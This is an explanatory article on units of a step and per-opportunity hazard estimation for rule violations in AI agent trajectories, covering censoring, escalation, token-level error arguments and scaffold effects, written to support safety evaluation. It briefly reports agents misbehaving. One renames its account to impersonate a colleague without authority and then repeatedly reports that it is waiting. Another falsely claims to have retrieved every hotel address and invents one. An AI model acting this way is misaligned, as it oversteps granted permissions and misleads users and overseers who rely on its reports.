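# Choosing the Unit of a Step and Counting Opportunities for Violation in AI Agent Trajectories

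## Agent trajectories and what a per-step violation rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using software tools. It may run commands, edit files, search the web or make payments, and it chooses each action based on earlier results. A long task can take hundreds of actions, and any of them might break a rule, such as a ban on deleting files or a requirement to ask before spending money. Researchers commonly report how often this happens as a rate per step.

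Researchers have no standard definition of a step. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Researchers must also choose whether to divide the number of violations by all the steps an agent took or only by those at which it could have broken the rule, and the two rates can easily differ by a factor of ten.

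### The agent loop

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's basic cycle in the documentation for its agent software. The model receives a prompt, the conversation so far, and a list of tools. It reasons about what to do and replies with text, tool requests, or both. The scaffold, the software around the model, runs those tools and returns the results as new input. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting any tools. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including everything the model wrote, every tool call, and every result.

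Researchers can define a step in a trajectory as a token, a tool call, a turn, or a subtask. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model produces one at a time. A tool call is one request by the model to run a function, such as a shell command or a payment. A turn is one complete reply by the model, including its reasoning and any tool calls, before new input arrives. A subtask is a part of the task with its own goal, and it usually spans several turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "turn" more broadly, for the whole path from a user's message to the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

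In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. In its first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the second it reads two files, in the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and in the fourth it reports that the tests pass. The run has four turns and five tool calls. The sample configurations in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* log turns, tool calls and tokens, so an analyst can choose the unit after the run.

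A long trajectory may contain very few actions that matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message to the wrong colleague changed anything outside the agent. The agent had no authority to rename accounts, so its violation rate was one in 98 if every action counts as a step, or one in two if only actions with an outside effect count.

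### Violations, hazards and runs that end early

A violation is an agent action that breaks a rule or limit that applies to the task. The simplest per-step measure is the raw rate, which is the total number of violations divided by the total number of steps. It doesn't show when the violations happened or whether a few runs produced most of them.

The hazard does take account of order, because it is the probability of a first violation at a given step among runs that have had none before. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) explains the version in which time is divided into intervals. For each interval, the analyst counts only the risk set, meaning the subjects who are still under observation and have not yet had the event. For agents, the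 risk set at step 30 consists of the runs that reached step 30 without a violation. Suppose researchers start 1,000 runs, of which 50 break the rule before step 30 and another 150 end before then without a violation. That leaves 800 runs in the risk set, and if 8 of them break the rule at step 30, the hazard there is 1%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 0.8%, which is too low, because 200 of those runs could not have had a first violation at that step.

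Many runs reach a limit on turns or spending without a violation, so nobody knows what the agent would have done next. Statisticians call such a run censored. It belongs in the risk set for every step it reached and leaves the set afterwards. Suresh and colleagues warn that predictions become biased when analysts ignore or exclude censored cases. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents 20 steps at which to wait for a larger reward or claim a smaller one and end the run. They studied early claims, which are lapses in consistency rather than broken rules. Of 84,540 runs, about 6% ended in a claim at the outset and 17.6% had done so by the last step, so more than four fifths were censored. An analyst who excluded the censored runs would conclude that every agent eventually claims the smaller reward. The figures also imply that the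 hazard fell from about 6% at the outset to an average of less than 1% a step afterwards.

Censoring does little harm when the designers set the limit in advance. If a supervisor instead stops runs that seem likely to go wrong, the remaining runs are safer, and the estimated hazard at later steps is too low. Bouke therefore holds that hazards can be estimated only if the limit does not depend on the trajectory. Few evaluations publish enough to check this. In Bouke's audit, 79 of the 102 evaluations did not separate runs that had exhausted their budget from runs that had failed, and outsiders cannot reconstruct the risk set without that distinction.

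### The constant-hazard formula

The simplest model gives every step the same hazard, *p*. A run then gets through its first step without a violation with probability 1 − *p*, through two steps with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one violation in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At *p* = 0.01, the chance of no violation is 50.5% after 68 steps and falls below one half at 69.

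*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this model to task failures, using minutes of human working time instead of steps. Under this constant-hazard model, an agent's chance of failing in the next minute does not depend on how far it has come, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also measures task success, and found that the constant-hazard curve fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. Most of the evidence for the constant-hazard model comes from task success, and an agent that fails tasks at a steady rate does not necessarily break rules at a steady rate.

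The formula also assumes that every run lasts all *n* steps. Runs often end sooner because the agent finishes or stops to ask for help, and Bouke treats these endings as events that compete with a violation. If each step carries a 10% chance of a violation and a separate 10% chance of finishing, 44.6% of runs have a violation within ten steps. The formula would give 65.1%.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version that does not assume a constant hazard or independent steps. Suppose the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, whatever has happened so far. Then at each opportunity, at most a fraction 1 − ε of the runs that are still clean remain so, and the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*. They add that *n* counts the points at which the agent could have committed the violation,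 not turns of dialogue.

### Average hazard and the hazard of a single run

"Hazard" can refer to two quantities. The average hazard at step *t* is the share of runs still at risk that have their first violation at that step. The history-specific hazard is the probability that a particular run has its first violation at step *t*, given everything that has happened in it before then. Shen and colleagues use the history-specific definition. The average hazard is the mean of the history-specific hazards over the runs still at risk. Because the set of runs at risk changes from step to step, the average can change even when no individual run's hazard does.

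*Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives an example of a trial in which half the patients carry an unknown gene. Carriers have a constant hazard of death of 0.5 per unit of time, and the other patients have one of 0.1, so the average hazard starts at 0.3. Of 500 patients, 173 are still alive at time 5, and only 21 of them are carriers. The average hazard among survivors has therefore dropped to about 0.15, even though each patient's own hazard has stayed the same.

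Agent tasks differ in much the same way. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, 256 pairings of a model with a simulated world produced at least one breach of a permission rule, and in 68% of them the breach recurred in at least one other run. Some of that recurrence would appear even if every pairing carried the same risk. But in seven worlds, agents reached all the required outcomes 52 times and never passed the strict check, which is hard to attribute to chance. When risk is this uneven, high-risk runs tend to break the rule early and leave the risk set, so the average hazard drifts downwards. This can hide a rise in hazard within each run.

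The same problem arises in the study of task failures. METR, which evaluates AI models, plots each model's success rate against the time humans need for a task. Ord found that a constant hazard was consistent with those curves, but noted that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the combined hazard seem to fall. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that it does fall. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a curve of either standard shape, even if known exactly, cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because their agreement indicates how much the tasks differ. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found evidence against a steady or falling hazard for five frontier models in one release of the data. This finding depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in the next release the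 result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

### Independent steps and escalation

Under an independent per-step hazard, earlier events in a run do not affect the chance that the agent commits a violation at the next step. State-dependent escalation means that earlier events raise that chance even when the opportunity for violation is the same. A rising average hazard does not establish escalation, because the opportunities may come late in the run.

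Two papers give reason to take escalation seriously. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that deciding one item correctly makes an agent more likely to commit a violation on a similar item later in the session. Ordinary task errors can also compound. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), one tool call off the expected path made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

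This distinction affects how long an operator can leave an agent to work. For example, one hypothetical agent has a hazard of 1% at every step, while another has a hazard that starts each run at 0.02% and rises evenly to 2% at step 100. In a single 100-step run, the chance of at least one violation is 63% for the first agent and 64% for the second. If an operator instead splits the work into ten fresh runs of ten steps each, the overall chance is still 63% for the first agent but falls to about 10% for the second, provided that a fresh start clears whatever caused the rise.

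Short tests of the escalating agent can badly underestimate the risk of longer runs. Ten-step runs would give an average hazard of 0.11% per step. If the operator could tolerate a 10% chance of a violation, the constant-hazard formula would then permit 95 steps, but the true chance over 95 steps is about 60%. Bouke derives a largest safe budget from constant hazards and warns that the bound no longer holds once hazards change during a run.

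The hazard can also fall from one opportunity to the next. Shen and colleagues show that a violation becomes certain in the long run if the lower bounds on the hazard at successive opportunities add up to infinity, as they do for any constant above zero. A positive hazard alone does not guarantee this. If the hazard at the *k*th opportunity were 1% divided by *k*², the agent would have about a 98% chance of never breaking the rule, however long it worked.

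### One set of runs, five rates

An invented example shows how the choice of unit affects a violation rate. Researchers record 1,000 runs, each with 40 turns, 60 tool calls, 20,000 tokens, 5 subtasks and 4 opportunities to break a certain rule. At each opportunity the agent has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, regardless of what it did earlier, and the run continues after a violation. The expected number of violations across the 4,000 opportunities is 80. Each run has a 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, chance of at least one violation, so the 80 violations fall in about 78 runs, a few of which have more than one. These totals don't depend on when the opportunities occur.

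| Unit | Number in 1,000 runs | Violations per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Tool call | 60,000 | 0.13% |
| Token | 20 million | 4 per million |
| Subtask | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| Opportunity | 4,000 | 2% |

All five rates are correct, and each suits a different question. A company whose staff review every tool call can expect one violation in 750 calls, while a supervisor who approves whole turns can expect one in 500 turns. Someone who knows only how many tokens a fleet of agents will use next month can forecast violations from the rate per million tokens, as long as the work stays the same. A manager who assigns work by the subtask can use the 1.6% rate. A researcher who wants to know how the agent acts when it has the chance to break the rule needs the 2% rate.

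## Tokens as steps

For each token, a language model computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text from which the model computes the next probabilities. Picking a token is the smallest choice in a trajectory, so the token is the finest unit into which an analyst can divide one.

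### The probability of an action

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it (*Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, 2025). Suppose the command "rm beta.log", which deletes a file, consists of three tokens. If the model gives "rm" a probability of 10%, then "beta" 40%, and then ".log" 95%, the probability of the command is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 3.8%. Products of many probabilities become tiny, so researchers usually add their logarithms instead. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, scored commands this way in an experiment where agents had to move files without touching locked ones.

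The 3.8% applies to one exact string. The agent could delete the same file with another command or a short program, and it could reason in countless ways beforehand. The probability of the violation is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would lead to it. Nobody can list them all, so researchers run the agent many times and count the violations.

Some tokens determine much more of an action than others. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, starts its output with a special marker token exactly when the model has decided to call a tool. In the deletion example, ".log" determines almost nothing once the model has written "rm" and "beta". No file is deleted until the scaffold runs the finished command.

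### The per-token error argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that errors must accumulate in any model that writes token by token. His lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) defines *e* as the probability that each token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is the constant-hazard formula with tokens as steps. LeCun concluded that such models cannot be made factual or non-toxic without a major redesign. He repeated the argument in 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

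If *e* is 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer falls to one half after about 700 tokens. For a run of 20,000 tokens to have a one-half chance of containing no error, *e* would have to be about one in 29,000.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three premises: every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. But the argument doesn't need independence, because the bound Shen and colleagues proved requires only a minimum chance of error at every token. To rebut the argument, critics therefore have to show that most tokens carry almost no risk or that models can repair their errors.

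### Decisive tokens

Several groups have measured how unevenly uncertainty and risk are spread over tokens, nearly always in mathematics rather than in rule-breaking. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. Entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the possible next tokens, and is close to zero when one token is almost certain. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth exceeded 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were words such as "however" and "suppose", which start a new line of reasoning, while the least uncertain were often word endings and fragments of code. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 11 percentage points higher on the 2025 competition when trained on only the most uncertain fifth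 of its tokens than when trained on all of them.

Entropy doesn't necessarily track risk, because a model can be confident and wrong. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how single tokens affect the final answer. Seven models each attempted 230 mathematics problems once. After each token of a solution, the researchers had the model complete the rest 64 times and recorded how often the answer was correct. They called a token a cliff if it lowered the success rate by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise, which in practice meant at least 18 points. In one solution, the cliff was a "7", an extra factor in the factorization of 1,092.

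The 709 cliffs occurred in 358 of the 1,610 solutions. For solutions with a wrong answer, the researchers generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school-level problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it. Some other gaps were small, such as 38% compared with 36% for Qwen3-4B on the same set, where only four solutions qualified. The number of cliffs also depends heavily on the threshold. Raising the basic threshold from 10 points to 20 leaves 202 of the 709 cliffs.

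Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's cliffs were tokens that the model chose with near certainty, so a search for uncertain tokens would have missed them. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates only at the ends of four-token chunks, they found just 41% of the cliffs, partly because a drop and a recovery within the same chunk cancel out.

This line of work goes back to 2024, when Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* described how Phi-4's developers built training data around "pivotal tokens", which sharply raise or lower the chance of success. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) looked for the token at which a wrong solution by a Llama model no longer had any measurable chance of success. Such a token turned up in all 100 wrong solutions from one set of problems and in 99 of 100 from another.

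Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, turn the idea of decisive tokens into a direct reply to LeCun. They divide the *n* tokens of an output into *k* key tokens, with error rate *e*₁, and the rest, with a much lower rate *e*₂. The chance of a correct output is then roughly

(1 − *e*₁)^*k* × (1 − *e*₂)^(*n* − *k*)

An estimated 5% to 10% of tokens are key tokens. Much of the evidence for that figure concerns which tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, rather than where errors occur.

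Having few key tokens slows the decline in the chance of a correct output but does not stop it. If 9% of tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others are perfect, an output of 1,000 tokens is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is down to about 0.01%. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, *n*. If *k* levelled off at 50, the chance would never fall below 60%. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

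### Independence and recovery

Errors are not independent in at least some settings. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Models that answered without first reasoning made more mistakes in later turns when the record of earlier turns contained planted wrong answers. This does not affect LeCun's formula, which gives the chance of no error at all, because a run without errors has no earlier errors to influence later turns. However, even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. The risk of a first error therefore rose as the run grew longer, which does affect the formula.

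Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. The best of them at the time, GPT-5, could complete more than 2,100 of these steps in one turn with at least a 50% chance of making no mistake. If the chance of error is the same at every step, that is about one error in 3,000 steps of several tokens each.

Models often recover from errors in their reasoning. About a third of the solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff still ended with the correct answer. In one of them, the success rate fell to 16%, then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic. In an experiment reported in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of correct reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and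 reached a wrong answer in 28%.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it covered often failed to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in text from someone else. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) also argues formally that quality falls with length, but its argument assumes that later tokens cannot undo an error, which is the point in dispute.

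Miranda suggests treating a language model as either on track or off track, with some chance of returning after it leaves the track. If the chance of leaving is 0.1% per token and the chance of returning is 1% per token, the language model is on track about 91% of the time in the long run, however much it writes. Miranda proposes to test this against real systems but reports no results.

LeCun's premises apply differently to rule violations than to wrong answers. An agent can drop a bad plan while it is still reasoning, but reconsidering does not reverse a payment that has gone through, so his premise of no recovery holds for executed actions. His premise that every token carries equal risk is much less accurate for violations than for mathematics, because a violation can occur only when the agent completes a command or a message. Any exponential formula for violations should therefore count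 opportunities for violation, as the bound of Shen and colleagues does.

### How verbosity distorts a per-token rate

Models differ greatly in how much they write before they act. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decision points per model from their file-locking task and had the model reason before issuing its next command. The median reasoning length was 1,717 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 162 for Qwen3.5-9B. If both models broke the rule in 1% of commands, those lengths would give about 6 violations per million tokens for Qwen3-8B and 62 for Qwen3.5-9B.

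The actual counts were 3 violations for Qwen3-8B and 2 for Qwen3.5-9B, too few to rank the models. But Qwen3.5-9B, which had fewer violations, would look about seven times worse if measured per token. These ratios are approximate because a rate depends on the mean length, not the median, and 106 of Qwen3-8B's 400 pieces of reasoning hit the 3,000-token limit.

Padding can make an agent look safer without changing what it does. In another part of the experiment, the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning with the same number of dots. The model broke the rule 27 times in 400 decisions, compared with 22 with no reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the dots counted as steps, the violation rate per token would fall roughly a hundredfold.

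A model's verbosity also depends on its set-up. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn when the scaffold deleted its earlier reasoning and about 3,600 when the scaffold kept it. It broke the rule 14 times in 500 runs when the scaffold deleted the reasoning and 10 times when the scaffold kept it, but its rate per character was about 65% higher when the reasoning was kept. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes a robot agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that used 816,000 tokens to solve one task through separate tool calls and 156,000 to solve it by writing code to control the robot.

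### Hidden reasoning and different tokenizers

Some developers publish only a summary of their models' reasoning or a count of its tokens. With the count, an outsider can calculate a rate per token for a whole run, but cannot tell at which token a plan to break the rule first appeared. Without the count, the outsider can divide only by the number of visible tokens. In the file-locking task, a command written without reasoning took at most 12 tokens. If Qwen3-8B produced reasoning of its median length and that reasoning were hidden, the model's apparent rate per token would therefore rise more than a hundredfold.

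Even with everything published, tokens from different models are not the same unit. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and a file name that is two tokens for one model may be four for another. If one tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text, the violation rate per token is 17% lower for identical behaviour. Token positions also differ between tokenizers, so when Ko and colleagues wanted to compare two models at exactly the same token, they had to choose two sizes of Qwen3, which share a tokenizer. Counting characters avoids the differences between tokenizers, but a more verbose model still has a lower rate for the same number of violations.

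### What token counts are good for

Token counts are a natural measure of cost, since developers commonly charge by the token. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows an agent only the tools it is likely to need next. GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks with this system as with the full list of tools, while reading 61% fewer tokens per step.

Operators also use tokens to limit how long an agent can work, which affects how many chances it has to break a rule. If a budget of 100,000 tokens were used entirely for reasoning, Qwen3-8B could issue 58 commands and Qwen3.5-9B could issue 617, based on their median reasoning lengths in the file-locking task. If each command had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation would be 44% for Qwen3-8B and 99.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Anyone comparing violations per run under a shared token budget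 therefore needs to know how many commands each agent issued.

Tokens can also help explain violations when they are not the denominator. The context is all the text available to the model when it generates its next token, including instructions, tool results and its own earlier output. An analyst can record the context's length at each opportunity and check whether violations become more likely as it grows. A longer context usually also contains more past mistakes, so this check alone cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of those mistakes. Sinha and colleagues could separate them only because they controlled the number of errors in the record, and they found that longer contexts and more past errors each lowered accuracy.

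## Tool calls and turns as steps

Agents change files, accounts and other systems through tool calls, so most rules about an agent's actions are rules about its tool calls. A turn is everything the model outputs before it receives new input, and it may contain no tool calls, one, or many. The agent receives the results of those calls only after the turn ends, so a turn is the shortest part of a run after which the agent can adjust its actions to new information.

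In Anthropic's example of an agent that fixes failing tests, the third turn contains two calls, one to edit a file and one to run the tests again. The model requested both before it saw the result of either. If the edit had damaged the file, the agent could not have reacted until its fourth turn. An analyst who suspects that one successful violation encourages another should compare turns, because the model cannot use the result of one call when choosing another in the same turn.

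### Different meanings of "turn"

Developers use "turn" in a narrow and a broad sense. Anthropic defines a turn as one pass through the agent's loop. GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot coding agent, defines it as one call to the language model and its consequences. By contrast, OpenAI's *Running agents* treats a whole run as one "application-level turn", much as Bolin does for OpenAI's Codex. The test-fixing run has four turns in the narrow sense and one in the broad sense, so its violation rate per turn could differ fourfold between the two senses.

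Both senses can occur in one company's documentation. OpenAI uses the narrow sense in its agent software reference to explain the turn limit, which applies to individual calls to the model. Anthropic mostly uses the narrow sense too, but if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its limit, the software starts what Anthropic calls a new turn and restarts the count. A session with a limit of 20 turns can therefore contain more than 20.

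Anthropic now counts the final reply towards the turn limit, so a limit of three would stop the test-fixing agent before it could report its success, and the run would be censored. An earlier version of Anthropic's page counted only turns with tool calls, and the same run would finish under that rule.

A turn can also span several log entries. Anthropic's software produces a separate message for each piece of a reply, such as a passage of text or a tool call. The test-fixing run has four turns and five tool calls but six messages from the model. Messages from the same reply share an identifier, so an analyst can group them into turns.

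### Hard cases

This table applies the narrow definition of a turn to cases in which the count is easy to get wrong.

| What the agent does | Tool calls | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Requests five deletions in one reply | 5 | 1 |
| Runs one script that deletes 1,000 files | 1 | 1 |
| Writes a script in one reply and runs it in the next | 2 | 2 |
| Runs code that calls a payment tool 20 times | 1 by the model, 20 by the code | 1 |
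| Gives work to a second agent, which makes 12 calls in 8 turns | 13 | 9 |
| Replies with text only | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a false statement in its final report | 0 | 1 |

If all five deletions in the first row break a rule, the agent commits five violations in one turn. The rate is 100% per call but 500% per turn, which cannot be a probability. To estimate the hazard per turn, an analyst should record only whether each turn contains at least one violation. The order of calls within a turn can also be misleading, because Anthropic's software may run several read-only calls at the same time, though it runs calls that change something one after another.

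Running a script that deletes 1,000 files counts as one action and therefore one violation. An agent that deleted the same files one by one, with one call per turn, would commit 1,000 violations in 1,000 turns. The damage is the same, but the second agent had 999 more chances to stop. Both agents have a 100% violation rate per call, so researchers who care about the damage also need to record the number of files deleted.

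When an agent writes a script in one turn and runs it in the next, the violation normally belongs to the call that runs it, because the script doesn't affect any files until then. That call may look harmless because the command "python cleanup.py" doesn't show what the script does, so a reviewer who reads each call in isolation could approve both. To judge the second call, the reviewer needs a link to the first. An analyst looking for the origin of the violation should also examine the earlier turn, although the agent could still have decided not to run the script.

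Code can also make tool calls. Each ordinary tool call requires the model to process the conversation again, but a program can make many calls in a loop without going back to the model, as Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* explains. According to Anthropic's documentation, each call made this way has a "caller" field in the log that identifies the code responsible. An analyst who ignored this field would count 21 calls in the payment example, although the model made only one request.

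The payments leave 20 log entries because the code makes them through a tool, while the 1,000 deletions leave only one because the script acts on the files directly. The model made a single decision in each case, so the difference is in the logging. An analyst who wants a rate that describes the model's decisions should therefore count the model's own requests, though each of the 20 payments matters when checking spending.

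Work given to a second agent is easy to miss. In Anthropic's software, the second agent sends back only its final response, so the main agent's conversation contains one call and one result. For example, the full record might contain nine turns and one violation by the second agent, while the main agent's conversation contains one turn and no violations. The software's usage figures can mislead in the same way, because one covers only the main agent and another covers every agent. OpenAI's software also lets an agent hand over the conversation entirely. The new agent continues in the same loop, so the log needs to show which agent wrote each reply.

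A reply with text but no tool call usually ends the run. But in the autopilot mode of GitHub's agent, if the model hasn't marked the task as complete, the scaffold adds a user-role message urging it to keep working, and the loop continues. Replies without tool calls can therefore occur mid-run, where they lower the violation rate per turn but not the rate per call. The added message also prolongs a run that would otherwise have ended, which gives the agent more chances to break a rule.

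An agent can break a rule through text alone. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which uses 596 records of agent runs to test whether AI models can find safety failures, treats false reports as violations. In one record, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels and one lookup times out. The agent then tells the user that it has retrieved every address and invents the missing one. No tool call contains this violation, so an analyst who counts only tool calls must either leave it out or add it to the numerator without a matching step in the denominator. The turn is the better unit for rules about what an agent tells people.

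### How scaffolds change step counts

*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a scaffold by three procedures, which choose the text the model sees, carry out the model's actions, and decide when to stop. Each can change the number of steps in a run.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared published runs of two open-source coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, on real software problems. SWE-agent's runs were usually two to three times as long. On one set of problems, SWE-agent averaged 158 steps in successful runs and 178 in failed runs, while OpenHands averaged 61 and 80.

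The scaffold may not explain the whole difference. The SWE-agent runs were from May 2025 and used a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, while the OpenHands runs were from October 2024. The averages for successful runs also cover different problems, because SWE-agent solved many that OpenHands did not. Majgaonkar and colleagues also counted each piece of reasoning, each action and each result as a separate step. If every action came with reasoning and a result, 158 steps would be only about 53 actions.

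Comparing scaffolds with the same model gives a smaller effect. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs, using the tool call as the unit. On 110 shared tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 at its "high" reasoning setting averaged 33.2 calls in a general scaffold similar to SWE-agent and 39.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The reasoning setting had a larger effect than the scaffold. In Claude Code, the average rose from 31.3 calls at the lowest setting tested to 54.4 at the highest, and more than half of the extra calls went to exploring and reading files. If a rule concerns only edits, the extra exploring and reading lowers the violation rate per call even if edits break the rule just as often.

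A newer model may also pack more work into each call. In the general scaffold, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 calls per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its edits through short Python scripts, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4. If both models broke a rule once in every ten runs, the rate per call would be 0.41% for GPT-5.4 and 0.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model would look almost twice as bad because it used fewer calls. Not every model family follows this trend, since Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 calls, about the same as Opus 4.6.

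The same action can look different in the logs of different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 made 92% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in Claude Code, but only 37% in a general scaffold, where it often used shell commands instead. Counting calls to the editing tool would miss most of the edits there. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote a program that classifies calls by what they do. It matched the consensus of six AI models on a call's main purpose 82% of the time, so this method also makes errors.

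Some scaffolds have no formal tool calls. Of the five scaffolds in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026), four pass structured requests to named tools, while the fifth, mini-swe-agent, runs the block of shell commands the model writes in its reply. A block can contain one command or dozens, so an analyst has to decide whether to count blocks or commands.

Scaffolds can change the length of a run without much effect on its outcome. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models attempted 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. Yet Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in a scaffold called Pi, while GLM-5.3's token use was about the same in all three scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites earlier work in which scaffolds differed by up to 40-fold in tokens per solved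 task. These figures are for tokens rather than calls or turns.

Scaffolds also prompt or perform some steps. In *MedicalHarness*, a scaffold may prompt the model to summarize earlier events, and these summaries count towards the run's budget. *Finding the Right Fit* separates steps that the model initiates, steps that the scaffold prompts, and steps that the scaffold performs. A violation rate for the model should leave out steps that the scaffold performs, because the model makes no choice in them. The model does write the summaries, but writing them gives it no chance to break a rule about files or payments.

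### How benchmarks number steps

Benchmarks that locate mistakes within a run differ in which messages they number. In *HINTBench*, Wang and colleagues number every message from 0, including the opening instructions, the user's requests and tool results, and identify each violation by the number of the agent message that contains it. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) label only the agent's messages, whether or not they contain tool calls.

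Suppose a run like the hotel example consists of opening instructions, a request, two lookups with their results, and the false claim. The claim is message 6 in HINTBench's numbering but only the agent's third message in AgentProcessBench's. It has no number in a list of tool calls, because the list ends with the second lookup. The violation rate is 14% (one in seven) if every message is a step and 33% (one in three) if only the agent's messages are. The gap between the two numberings widens as a run goes on, and the agent's tenth message would be number 20 in HINTBench. A plot of violations against step number would therefore show them much later in HINTBench, even if the agents in both benchmarks behaved identically.

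HINTBench accepts a predicted location within three messages of the correct one. When messages from the agent and its tools alternate, this allows an error of one turn in either direction. Even with this tolerance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 located only 59% of the violations when it had five broad categories to look for, while human reviewers located 89%. Estimating a hazard for each step depends on labels that place violations at the correct steps, so automatic labelling can distort the estimate.

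The labels in AgentProcessBench cover ordinary task errors as well as breaches of policy. Under its error-propagation rule, annotators mark every later step that depends on a mistake as incorrect, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. One mistake can produce a long series of incorrect steps. In failed runs of τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, agents averaged 15.8 steps, 48% of them incorrect. That is more than seven incorrect steps per run, but many of them may stem from the same mistake. To estimate a hazard, an analyst should use only the first error in each run.

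An agent can also raise its share of correct steps by giving up. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model that Fan and colleagues used to generate runs, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on difficult tasks and so avoided further errors.

### An audit of 102 safety evaluations

Bouke's audit of evaluations published between January 2025 and late September 2026 measures how widespread the disagreement over units is. Bouke searched preprint listings, conference pages and developers' publications, followed citations, and stopped when two successive rounds found nothing new. To qualify, an evaluation had to let an agent act over more than one step and measure at least one behaviour of interest, such as unauthorized actions or persistence at an impossible task. For each evaluation, Bouke used a fixed form to record the unit of a step and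 the budget, which is the most steps a run may take.

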